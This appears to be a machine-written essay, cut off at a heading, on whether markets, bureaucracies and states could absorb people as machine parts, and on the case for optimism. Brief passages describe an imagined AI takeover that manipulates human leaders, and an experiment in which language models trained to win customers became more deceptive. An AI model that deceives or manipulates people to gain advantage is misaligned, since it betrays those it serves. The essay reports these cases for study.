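# Could humans be absorbed into machine-like social systems? The threat to the species and the case for optimism

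## What the fear of absorption is, and the view opposed to it

The fear of absorption is the fear that markets, bureaucracies, firms and states will turn people into their working parts, until little that is human is left. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described this fear in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In the first edition he called the book a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings" and criticised organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. In the revised edition of 1954, he wrote that when a bureau, large laboratory, army or corporation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", and not as responsible human beings, it matters little that they are made of flesh and blood. Whatever is used as an element in a machine, he argued, is an element of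 that machine.

On this view, only a part's use matters, not its material. A clerk who must refuse every claim that lacks the right form, whatever the clerk thinks of it, does the work of a switch. Wiener thought this endangered others as well as the clerk. A decision-making machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, and he expected organisations built out of people to do the same. His illustration was W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener complained that the Americans of his day had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His remark about organisations describes what happens if they use people in this way, but does not establish how many do so or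 whether the number is growing.

Absorption happens when a person comes to live as a part of a social system, keeping it running rather than pursuing their own ends. Some writers call it assimilation. These systems are machine-like because they run on rules, can replace any member, and can produce outcomes that no member wants. The pessimistic thesis is that social systems increasingly use people as parts, and that this could end humanity or permanently diminish it. The optimistic thesis is that such systems mostly enlarge human lives, and that people can still correct them.

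The philosopher Toby Ord supports the historical half of the optimistic thesis. In *The Long Reflection*, Ord (2020) concedes that it can be hard to tell from year to year whether things are improving, but he argues that over centuries persecution and intolerance have clearly declined while personal freedoms and political equality have grown. He adds that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go. Ord is also a leading writer on threats to humanity's survival, so believing in past progress doesn't rule out fear for the future.

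Much of the dispute is about what would count as evidence. Figures on health, income and legal rights show whether people live better, but not who controls the system they live in. A well-paid and long-lived employee may spend a career working towards goals that nobody chose, while another may gladly do machine-like work for eight hours a day because the wage pays for everything that matters in the other sixteen. The optimist therefore has to show both that people live better and that they can still change the system when it harms them. The pessimist has to show that people are increasingly used as parts, and explain why this trend would not stop or reverse.

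### Absorption, replacement and takeover

Absorption is one of three different outcomes that are often grouped together. In absorption, the system keeps people and uses them. The German sociologist Max Weber described a case in a speech available in English as *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*. He said that a modern firm measures each worker's performance mathematically, so that the worker becomes a little cog, knows it, and thinks only about becoming a bigger one.

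Replacement leaves people with nothing to do in the system. For example, a company's software might design the goods, sell them to other companies' software and reinvest the profit, while the former staff live on whatever income the owners or the state still give them. AI researchers call a slow, society-wide version of this "gradual disempowerment".

In a takeover, a hostile agent overpowers people. Stephen Hawking and several colleagues described one in an open letter about AI, which *The Kingdom of Machines*, an essay on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, quotes. They imagined a technology that outsmarts financial markets, manipulates human leaders and develops weapons that people cannot understand. Such an agent need not hate anyone, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the essay also quotes, compares it to a hurricane, which is strong but indifferent.

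Wiener distinguished takeover from absorption. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's earlier book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would gather data on production, markets and average psychology and work out the state's best decisions. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to control humanity by itself. He was more afraid that a small group would use it to control everyone else, or that political leaders would adopt techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had conceived them. His reassurance about takeover was based on the computers of the early 1950s and does not automatically apply to AI today, but his worry about political techniques did not depend on how good the computers were.

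Absorption, replacement and takeover call for different defences. Whoever runs a system that needs workers has to keep them alive and reasonably willing, and the workers can strike. Neither is true once machines have replaced them, and defending against a takeover is more a matter of security than of bargaining. But absorption can also lead to replacement, because an organisation that has reduced a job to rules any person could follow has already done much of the work needed to give that job to a machine.

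### How a future full of people could be a catastrophe

Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002, defined it as a risk that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ord similarly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*), and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction.

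Neither definition requires that everyone die. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity gets locked into. The three kinds are a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives intact but in a terrible form, with little or no value. A fully absorbed humanity would be in the third category. Billions of people might be alive, fed and busy, and the catastrophe would be the loss of everything that they and their descendants could otherwise have become.

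A world like that could last even if its inhabitants disliked it. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes Ord's division of dystopias into those that some people force on the rest, those that nobody wants and those that most people want. To illustrate the unwanted kind, it borrows a toy example from the blogger Scott Alexander. In his imagined society, one rule requires everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and a second requires everyone to join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. Anyone who stops the shocks is killed, and so is anyone who spares the offender, because that breaks the second rule. Obeying is therefore each inhabitant's best choice as long as the others obey, and the practice continues although everyone hates it. The example shows that a system without a single supporter is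 possible, but not how common such systems are. Real people can also talk, organise and repeal a rule together, which Alexander's inhabitants have no good way of doing.

A dystopia that most people want is harder to recognise, because few people inside it complain, and harder to call a catastrophe without taking sides in ethics. The EA Forum entry points out that a classical utilitarian, who wants as much positive experience as possible, might count even a world where everyone lives like today's most privileged people as a dystopia, if it became permanent and shut out something vastly better. Almost any stable society would fail such a demanding standard, which weakens the objection to absorption in particular.

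Whether absorption counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how the loss is defined. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) asks whether it should be a loss of potential or of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose that people in a machine-like society could still reform it, but almost certainly never will. Their potential is arguably intact, because a better future remains possible, but the expected value of their future has collapsed. Pessimists who fear a slow drift into absorption therefore have an easier case under the expected-value definition, because the other definition also requires them to show that reform has become impossible.

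### Butler, Weber and Forster

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius", the English writer Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life. He argued that their usefulness to people drove their development as natural selection drives that of animals and plants, and that people were steadily giving them more power to regulate themselves. He wrote that every day more men were becoming slaves who tended machines, and predicted that man would eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

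The letter's tone is mocking, but it contains a serious argument about dependence. Butler thought that domesticated humans would "probably" be better off than in their wild state, because the machines would need them for repair and reproduction and so would treat them kindly. He also saw that this protection would end if machines ever learned to reproduce without help. Even while the dependence lasts, his comparison with livestock is weaker than he supposed. He believed that people generally treated their cattle and sheep with great kindness, but farmers' need for animals has not secured good lives for those in the modern meat industry. Ord lists the treatment of these billions of animals among the injustices of the present.

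Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. He returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its machines. As Utopia or Dystopia recounts, the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians includes an admission that suddenly withdrawing steam power would not restore the old life. Steam power had allowed the population to multiply, so without it there would be too many people and too little food. In this account, the system becomes harder to leave as more lives depend on it, even if no tyrant forces people to stay.

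Butler wrote about engines, and Weber applied the image to the economy and the office. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber (1905) argued that the Puritans had chosen to treat work as a religious calling, but "we are forced to do so", because an economic order tied to machine production now determines the life of everyone born into it. He wrote that concern for material goods was supposed to lie on the saint's shoulders like a light cloak, but the cloak became "an iron cage", in the best-known English translation.

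The phrase "iron cage" is Talcott Parsons's translation of Weber's *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which means a shell as hard as steel. Peter Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, argues that the translation changes the meaning, because a shell suggests that capitalism has produced a new kind of being, while a cage confines people without changing their powers. If Baehr is right, Weber was describing absorption rather than mere constraint, and removing the constraints would not be enough to undo it.

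Weber was less consistent about whether anything could undo it. In 1905 he wrote that nobody knew who would live in the cage in future, and he allowed for new prophets or a rebirth of old ideals. Four years later he told the Association for Social Policy, a German society of reform-minded scholars, that nobody could change the advance of bureaucracy, and that the great question was how to keep "a portion of mankind" free of it. He did not expect public ownership to help either, because officials who took over the mines would soon see the miners as any employer does. In the same speech, though, Weber said that France, America and England, whose officials Germans thought corrupt, had been far more successful in the world than Germany with its upright and precise bureaucracy. He offered no measure of success, but if he was right, rivalry between states does not always favour the most machine-like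 administration, which is an argument against his fatalism.

In the same year, E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) turned the idea into a story. People live underground in identical rooms, and the Machine brings them food, music and conversation. Officials kill infants who promise to be too strong, because an athlete would be unhappy there. Kuno, who has climbed to the surface without permission, tells his mother that people exist only as blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". He describes people as already absorbed, and suggests that only the Machine's need for them prevents their replacement.

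Forster's main addition is an account of how a society stops correcting its faults. Nobody rules the society in his story. Its Central Committee announces changes that it did not cause, and as people learn their own duties better, they understand their neighbours' less. When the music develops a fault, they complain to a committee, which promises to forward the complaint, and after a while they hear the fault as part of the tune. They get used to foul bathwater in the same way. By the time the beds fail to appear, nobody understands the whole system well enough to mend it, and the underground civilisation dies, though a few exiles survive on the surface. Readers can check whether complaints in real societies lead to repairs or people merely stop complaining, though a story is not evidence that societies behave like this. Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul later built theories of whole societies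 on the same image.

### Assimilation into digital technology

Matt Jones, who lectured at Gresham College in London on 25 November 2025, gives a recent version of this fear in *Becoming AI* (Jones, 2025). He observes that public fear focuses on AI as an overlord, while the greater threat may be that people become more like AI, "more optimised, machinic, patterned, predictable". He reasons that AI systems produce fluent language without sharing a human form of life, and that if they cannot adapt to people, people who want to deal with them smoothly will have to adapt to them.

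The most extreme cases Jones describes are implants such as those of Neuralink, which ultimately hopes to integrate brain and machine. Small adjustments are far more common, as when people learn to press the right menu options on the telephone, phrase a prompt so that a chatbot answers well, or leave memory and navigation to a phone. Wearable monitors and smart glasses fall between the two. Jones compares the everyday process to Roman rule, which changed local habits through roads, language, law and commerce as well as conquest.

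Jones's examples do not all support the same conclusion. A telephone menu forces callers to use the machine's categories, but a chatbot accepts ordinary sentences, so in this respect machines have adapted to people. Handing over memory and decisions is a stronger example of absorption, because it can increase as the systems improve. Jones gives illustrations but no measurements of either tendency.

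He insists that "assimilation is not inevitable". Peoples absorbed into dominant cultures often kept their poetry, language and rituals, and he thinks users of digital technology can protect parts of life in a similar way, by spending time offline and using devices without addictive hooks. He also wants designers to treat AI as an instrument, like a violin, which has its own structure but depends on the player for feeling and meaning. These remedies suit people who can choose their tools, but they offer less to an employee whose firm chooses the tools and sets the rules, which is the situation that troubled Weber and Wiener.

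## When a society works like a machine and a person is absorbed by it

Each of the three features that make a social system machine-like can serve as a test. If the system runs on rules, someone who knows the rules can predict what will happen better than someone who knows the people. If its members are replaceable, it carries on much as before when somebody leaves. The last test is whether the system can produce outcomes that no member wants.

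The unwanted-outcome test is too easy to pass, because almost any group can produce something that nobody wanted. Four friends may end up at a restaurant they all dislike because each thought the others liked it. A stricter test is whether the outcome would continue after every member stopped wanting it and knew the others had too. Scott Alexander's imagined society of electric shocks passes this test, but the dinner doesn't, because the friends will leave once somebody admits to disliking the restaurant.

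### Five systems tested

An army comes close to passing all three tests. Regulations and orders cover dress, movement and the use of force, and ranks exist partly so that a sergeant can take over when a lieutenant dies. Two armies can also keep fighting a trench war that the soldiers on both sides hate. The answers are less clear for a single army, because its commanders usually want victory. Many armies also train junior officers to depart from the plan when circumstances change.

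A stock market passes the unwanted-outcome test more clearly. In a crash, each investor sells to avoid a loss, the selling pushes prices down, and many end up poorer than if everyone had waited. Any trader can also take another's place. But investors are hardly "members" in the way that soldiers are, because the exchange's rules cover how they trade and not what they buy, they come for their own ends, and they can leave by closing an account.

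Whether a firm passes the replacement test depends largely on its size. A bakery run by two sisters fails if it would close without them. A multinational can replace its chief executive and, over a few decades, its entire workforce, and still keep its name, contracts and debts. It is harder to say whether anyone wants what the multinational does. Shareholders want profit, but many own their shares through a pension fund and have no opinion about the product or the river that the factory pollutes.

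The Catholic Church is machine-like as an administration but much less so as a congregation. It has a detailed legal code, and its doctrine holds that a sacrament is valid whatever the priest's personal character, which makes priests replaceable in an unusually strict sense. But the same doctrine treats every soul as irreplaceable, and most believers want the Church to achieve what they think it is for.

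In a delivery app, software assigns the orders and sets the fees (a practice called algorithmic management), and anyone with a bicycle and a phone can replace a courier. When more couriers log on at dinner time to earn more, each waits longer for an order. It is hard to say who counts as a member of this system. If only the couriers do, the system can produce outcomes that no member wants, but if the owners do too, they may strongly want those outcomes.

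Systems pass the tests to different degrees, and a high score is not always bad. A blood bank runs on rules and can replace its donors and staff, yet few patients would prefer a more personal arrangement. The tests describe how a system works but don't measure what happens to the people in it.

### Megamachine and technique

Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology, thought the first great machines were made of people. *The First Megamachine* (Mumford, 1966) dates them to the early Pyramid Age, from the end of the fourth millennium BC, and credits kings with inventing them. Mumford called the whole structure of command a megamachine. He called it a "labour machine" when it dug canals or raised pyramids, and a "military machine" when it conquered.

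Mumford estimated that the 100,000 men who built the Great Pyramid, working as one unit of specialised and interlocking parts, could generate 10,000 horsepower. The number of men is an ancient estimate, and archaeologists now favour a much smaller one. Mumford's figures come to a tenth of a horsepower per man, about what a labourer can keep up through a working day. The organisation let one ruler direct energy that people would otherwise have spent on thousands of separate tasks, but it didn't increase the total.

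Kings needed more than overseers to command so many people, and Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine*, connects great public works with the belief that kings were divine. In the Third Dynasty of Ur, a period of vigorous building in Mesopotamia, every king except the founder claimed to be a god. Mumford also thought that these human machines could adapt more easily than a modern assembly line because they had no fixed external structure. If he was right, rulers could use people as machine parts long before modern technology. This makes the danger look more general, but also less likely to end humanity soon, since people have lived with such machines for about five thousand years.

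A megamachine fails the unwanted-outcome test in one respect, because the king wanted the pyramid. The French philosopher and theologian Jacques Ellul described a system with no such ruler. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he defined technique as all rationally developed methods that have "absolute efficiency (for a given stage of development) in every field of human activity". This includes filing systems, advertising campaigns and athletes' training plans as well as engines. Ellul thought that the choice between methods had become automatic, because the more efficient one wins, and that each technique creates problems that people solve with more technique. He later concluded that technology developed according to its own logic and had become an end in itself.

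One difficulty with this theory is that a method can only be efficient for a purpose, and someone has to choose that purpose. The quickest way to bury the dead, for example, is not the best way to mourn them. Governments have also given up methods that worked, as many did when they banned asbestos, a cheap and effective insulator, because it kills people. Ellul could reply that officials reached the ban through other techniques, such as medical statistics. But if adopting a method and banning it both count as evidence that technique is in control, the theory predicts very little. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people in an organisation that measures efficiency find it hard to argue for anything it does not measure.

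The two writers also disagreed about escape. Mumford ended the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1970) by writing that the gates of the technocratic prison would open as soon as people chose to walk out. That may be true of a system that rests on belief in a god-king, but it is less helpful where anyone who walks out alone suffers badly for it.

### How a group can hold a view that most of its members reject

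Mumford and Ellul described whole civilisations, while the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit worked on a much smaller scale and obtained a more exact result. They call an organisation a group agent if it forms judgments and acts on them in a way that cannot be reduced to its members' individual judgments. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) introduces the problem with an example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges vote as follows.

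| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the conclusion, the defendant wins by two to one. If they vote on each premise and the court then applies the law, it finds that there was a contract and a breach, so the defendant is liable. The court then holds a view that most of its judges reject, although no judge has reasoned badly. Judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the contract, judges 2 and 3 on the breach, and only judge 3 belongs to both. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

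Three judges can vote on two yes-or-no premises in 64 ways, six of which produce the dilemma. Real votes are not random, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often courts face it. With three premises, the group can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers denies a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each claim wins by two votes to one.

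A better voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet three conditions and always give the group rational views. The rule must accept any combination of rational individual views, give every member equal weight, and use only the votes for and against each proposition to decide the group's view on it, in the same way for every proposition. The group's views are rational, in their sense, if it answers every question, never accepts both a claim and its opposite, and accepts whatever follows from its other views.

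The judges' votes show why, at least for a group of three. Two judges accept "there was a contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "there was not both a contract and a breach". Since members and propositions count equally, the court must treat all three statements the same way. It contradicts itself if it accepts them all, and also if it rejects them all, because it would then hold that there was no contract and no breach, but also that there were both.

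A group therefore has to give something up. Its members can talk until their opinions align, let a chair or board settle conflicts, decide some questions first and derive the rest from those answers, or leave some questions open. List and Pettit observe that company directors often have the authority to keep the company consistent, whatever the members think, although shareholders can revolt.

The problem can also develop over time. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut all other spending. Most members may oppose those cuts, but the party can't refuse them without reversing an earlier vote or finding the money elsewhere. People can therefore end up serving a plan that few of them would have chosen as a whole.

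Group reasoning can also spare people a burden. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, imagines three workers who would accept a clocking-in system if it raised productivity or if it reassured them that everyone was doing their share. One believes it would raise productivity, another believes it would reassure them, and the third believes neither. Two of them therefore want the system, but a majority rejects each reason. If they vote on each reason rather than on the system itself, they avoid a control that most of them want.

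Pettit prefers groups to reason collectively where they can, even though a majority may then dislike the result. Members may share this preference. A judge who thinks the defendant is not liable may still want the court to give consistent reasons, because litigants can check them and appeal. So people can disagree with an outcome without being trapped by the system that produced it. The dilemma proves that an organisation can depart from its members' views without any tyrant or error, but a panel of three judges is very different from a society that has absorbed its people.

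### States, companies and AI models

In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) argues that people have lived with artificial agents for centuries, in the form of modern states, which date from the seventeenth century, and corporations, which came later. People built them to make life safer and easier, and they act on a scale that no individual can match. He credits them with helping to more than double life expectancy, and blames them for global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage. He calls the transformation they brought about the First Singularity, after the point when some futurists expect AI to change what it is to be human.

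Runciman starts from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which compares the state to a watch and calls it an artificial man. Hobbes did not think the state was clever. He believed crowds and parliaments were usually stupider than their members, and he wanted a mechanism that would work even with a fool in charge. Runciman concludes that the state is an agent because of what it can do, whether or not it can think. This claim is weaker than List and Pettit's, which attributes judgments to groups, and is easier to defend.

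Runciman thinks modern states and companies are more machine-like than ancient Rome because people can copy them. He infers from the prosperity of countries as different as Denmark and South Korea that the same blueprint works with very different people and places. The Catholic Church fits this distinction poorly, because he counts it among the pre-modern organisations, yet missionaries had set up its parishes and dioceses on several continents before the modern corporation existed.

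A hostile review in the New Statesman (2023) complained that Runciman's detachment from war, inequality and climate breakdown came across as political quietism. The complaint has some merit, because a minister or company director could use Runciman's argument as an excuse. He writes that if war or overconsumption ends the world, "it won't really be us who did it" but states and corporations.

Other scholars think it is a mistake to talk of agents. In a 2025 *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues describe markets, bureaucracies and democracies as technologies for processing information. A price, an election result or a figure for gross domestic product compresses the knowledge and wishes of millions of people into something others can use. The compression loses detail, sometimes with serious results. Before the 2008 financial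 crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

On this account, the large models behind chatbots do for written and visual culture what markets do for the economy. They summarise more human work than anyone could read and let people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

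The comparison suggests how people can feel like parts of a machine that has no aims of its own. An official who sees only categories may make a terrible decision about somebody who fits none of them, without wishing that person any harm. Farrell and Shalizi write in *AI as social technology* (2026) that markets and bureaucracies regularly appear monstrous to people disadvantaged by the power relations they create, although these systems have nothing that could reasonably be called intentions.

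The 2025 article also claimed that large models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this. That claim has held up poorly, because developers now use such models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little help. The comparison with markets can still hold, since a system can both summarise human culture and act on its own.

### The objection that only people act

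Individualists go further than Farrell and his co-authors and deny that any organisation acts. When a company "decides" to close a factory, directors raise their hands, a secretary types the minutes and a manager locks the gate. The question is still open in philosophy. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions. There is also a political reason for caution, since Runciman notes that people who want to silence individuals have regularly told them that the group thinks otherwise.

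The usual reply is that the members' opinions do not always explain what the group does. Two of the three judges did not believe the defendant liable, yet the court found liability, so the explanation has to include the rule for combining their votes. An individualist can agree, and add that people wrote this rule and people follow it. The two sides then agree about what happened in court, and disagree mainly about whether to call the court an agent.

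A person can fear absorption into a social system without believing that the system itself acts. Weber held in his writings on method that only individuals act, yet he feared bureaucracy. Pessimists need only show that the system would behave in much the same way if other people filled its posts, which can be true even if those people are the only agents.

Whether a group could feel anything matters more. List (2016), in *What is it Like to be a Group Agent?*, tentatively argues that companies, courts and states are agents without consciousness. If he is right, success does not make a company's life go better, because the company cannot enjoy it. A world in which organisations thrived and people were diminished would then harm people without benefiting anyone. Some writers, however, defend hive minds that would have experiences of their own. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*,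 draws a parallel between organisations and AI systems as non-human agents, and asks whether humans are always responsible for what such agents do.

### Four degrees of absorption

A system can absorb a person to four degrees. At the first, dependence, the person cannot readily live without the system. At the second, direction, the system's rules or officials decide what the person does. At the third, the system shapes what the person wants to do. At the fourth, the person loses a separate self and no longer has any point of view from which their own ends could differ from the system's.

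Mumford saw this last condition in the "omega point" of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected human minds to converge. Mumford objected that only organised intelligence, without love or life, would remain of humanity's autonomous nature.

Four cases show how the degrees can differ. The citizen in the last row is from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which the World State grows people in bottles for fixed castes, trains them in their sleep to like their place, and gives them a drug for any remaining unhappiness.

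| | Dependence | Direction | Shaping of wants | Loss of a separate self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented clerk | For wages | In working hours | Possibly | No |
| Monk | Almost complete | Almost complete | Yes, with consent | Partly, as a religious aim |
| Conscript | Complete while serving | Complete while serving | Often slight | No |
| Citizen of *Brave New World* | Complete | Complete | Almost complete | Nearly |

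A person can depend on a society without being absorbed by it. Most people in a city rely on strangers for food and water, and they can spend the time this saves on their own ends. A conscript has far less freedom, because officers decide when he sleeps and whether he risks his life. Yet he may still want to leave and count the days until his discharge. In that case the army has absorbed his conduct for a time but not his wants, and this can still be a grave wrong.

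A monk may have a more restricted daily life than a conscript, and also tries to change his own desires. But the Rule of St Benedict, which many monasteries follow, gives a newcomer a year's trial, during which he hears the whole rule three times and can leave. He also gives up his will to God, as he understands it, rather than to the monastery's financial interests. His life serves an end that he examined and accepted, though a critic may think him mistaken.

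Huxley's citizens never had that opportunity, but their absorption is still incomplete. Bernard Marx feels out of place, Helmholtz Watson wants to write something better than slogans, and the World State sends such people to islands. The rulers understand what they have taken from everyone else and want the result. This society is therefore less machine-like by the unwanted-outcome test than the one with the electric shocks.

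The clerk is the hardest of the four to judge, because if the office has taught the clerk to want exactly what it needs, their goals no longer conflict. It matters whether the clerk can examine and change those wants, and whether the office shaped them for the clerk's benefit or its own. The fact that someone else shaped them doesn't settle the question, since parents and schools shape everybody's wants.

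### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster studied adaptive preferences, which are wants that people form to suit the options left to them. The title comes from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberate efforts to change one's desires and from preferences learned by experience. Someone who has lived in both city and country and prefers the country will probably still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available, whereas the fox would want the grapes again if it could reach them.

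In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described a related process in institutions and whole societies, which he called reverse adaptation. People adjust their ends to suit the means they have, rather than the other way round. A school that can easily measure test scores, for example, may start to treat high scores as education itself. Unlike adaptive preference, which lowers a person's hopes to what is available, reverse adaptation can give an organisation new ambitions because it already has the equipment for them.

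Steve Fuller, in a 2015 essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, concluded from Winner's history that the main existential risk is adaptive preference formation, not annihilation. He argued that people come to want the world they think most likely because this makes them feel secure. Fuller was less alarmed by this than the term "existential risk" suggests. He thought the success of such a transition depends largely on whether people, perhaps in the next generation, change their values enough to approve of it, a standard that Huxley's World State meets. He conceded that people who held the old values might not consider the transition a success.

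If wants can adapt in these ways, a person's satisfaction is weak evidence about whether they have been absorbed. In an invented example, 80% of clerks who pursue their own ends say they are satisfied, as do 70% of clerks whose wants have shrunk to fit the job. An observer who starts out thinking the two kinds are equally common and then meets a satisfied clerk should lower the probability that the clerk has been absorbed only from 50% to about 47%. A dissatisfied clerk should raise it to 60%. With these figures, complaints are more informative than contentment, and in a society that conditioned people as effectively as Huxley's, contentment would be a sign of absorption.

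A critic can abuse this reasoning to dismiss anyone who is happy. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse ran this risk in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), where he argued that industrial society creates false needs and that the comfort of meeting them removes the motive to object. Someone then has to decide which needs are false, and the people who have those needs may reasonably question why Marcuse should decide for them. Adapting can also be wise rather than a sign of absorption, as when a dancer takes up teaching after an injury and comes to love it.

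Seeing what people do when their options widen is more informative. If clerks stay after another employer offers the same pay and more freedom, or conscripts enlist again after their discharge, their contentment counts for more as evidence. The same is true if they still approve of a want after learning how they came to have it. Where people have no alternatives to try, an observer cannot make these comparisons and has to rely on some view of what people need apart from what they say they want.

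## The argument that competition absorbs people

Pessimists usually argue from competition rather than from people's satisfaction, which is a poor guide to whether absorption will spread. If organisations that absorb people outgrow those that do not, a world of absorbed people can result even if nobody planned or wanted it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Social systems compete with one another for money, territory, members or attention.
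2. Systems that use people more completely grow faster than systems that leave people more of their lives.
3. Nobody can stay out of the competition for long.
4. Nothing stronger than the competition pushes back.
5. Therefore people gradually lose whatever they value that the systems do not need.

Scott Alexander, who invented the society of electric shocks, gave the best-known version of this argument in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and Alexander uses the name for competition that leaves all the competitors worse off. One of his fourteen examples is an island whose first rats have plenty to eat and compose works of art. They multiply until some must starve. A sect that gives up art to look for food loses fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat composes anything. Any sect that tries to revive art dies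 out. Alexander's general rule is that when competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value, those who do so prosper and the rest must do the same or fail. They end up in about the same relative positions as before, but without the thing they valued.

The rats lose their art only because composing takes time away from the search for food. If art had helped them find food, the same competition would have spread it. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the things people value hinder a system in competition more than they help it.

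### Firms, states and natural selection

Alexander compares the market with natural selection. Firms whose products customers want grow and others copy them, while the rest go bankrupt. A clothing manufacturer may want to pay his workers more, but if he does, cheaper rivals will take his customers. States compete in a similar way when each arms because its neighbours do.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point reply by the blogger Nintil, argues that real firms have more freedom than this. The manufacturer lacks a choice only under perfect competition, an economists' model in which no firm can charge more than its rivals. Real firms merge, form cartels and follow norms. Nintil quotes a PayPal founder on the company's race against Elon Musk's X.com, during which many PayPal staff worked 100-hour weeks. In March 2000 the two firms, afraid of a financial crash, agreed to merge on equal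 terms. Nintil also points out that people can act on a threat they foresee, whereas species can adapt to a meteorite's effects only after it lands.

However, a merger ends competition only between the firms that merge, and foresight can make matters worse. Bostrom (2004) observes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a state or group that expects to lose because of its pleasant but unproductive activities may cut them before any rival has overtaken it. The first premise is easiest to defend as a claim of degree, since competition is fierce in some trades and weak in others. The argument applies only where competition is fierce enough to ruin those who fall behind.

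There is a little experimental evidence that competitors drop what the contest does not reward, though it comes from AI models, not organisations. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a Language Log post, discusses a paper in which El and Zou trained language models to win simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. El and Zou found similar trade-offs when models competed for votes and for attention on social media. The experiment supports Alexander's rule about sacrifice, but it did not test whether honest sellers would go out of business.

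### How much of a person a system can profitably use

The clearest case for the second premise concerns software models of human brains, which do not exist yet. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers models accurate enough to replace people in almost any mental work. An employer could save a copy of such a worker at her most alert, run it for a task of less than an hour, delete it, and start the saved copy again for the next task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. The employer could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Loyalty would be easier to secure too, because a copy that runs only briefly has little time to change its mind.

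This works far better if the copies don't mind being deleted. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies that willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and argues that it would outproduce copies that wanted to go on living. Since copying is cheap, wages would fall to the cost of running the software. A modest advantage would then let the superorganism outbid everyone else for computers, and the copies that wanted to live could no longer afford the computers they need to exist.

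Human workers differ from these copies in every way that matters to the argument. Nobody can save a worker in their best state, and people get tired, bored and ill, so beyond some point, demanding more of them brings in less. Shulman himself cites research on how much fatigue and distraction reduce human output. The PayPal founder thought the 100-hour weeks were probably counterproductive, and said the aim had been to defeat X.com rather than to be productive. Nintil adds that a company that demands more work for more pay eventually runs out of people who want that bargain.

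A pessimist can accept this and still defend the premise, which only requires that the most profitable level of use be higher than workers would choose. Technology can raise that level. For example, a pill that safely replaced sleep would increase the number of hours an employer could profitably demand. Alexander includes physical limits among the things that now protect people, and he expects technology to weaken those limits.

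What a contest rewards matters as much as how fierce it is. Stuart Armstrong's *Moloch* illustrates this with election campaigns. Candidates will give up substance for appearance if appearance alone can win, but they have to keep a minimum of both if they also need voters who care about achievements. An employer who needs inventive staff as well as long hours is in a similar position, because exhausted people are seldom inventive.

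### An absorbing firm with a 2% advantage

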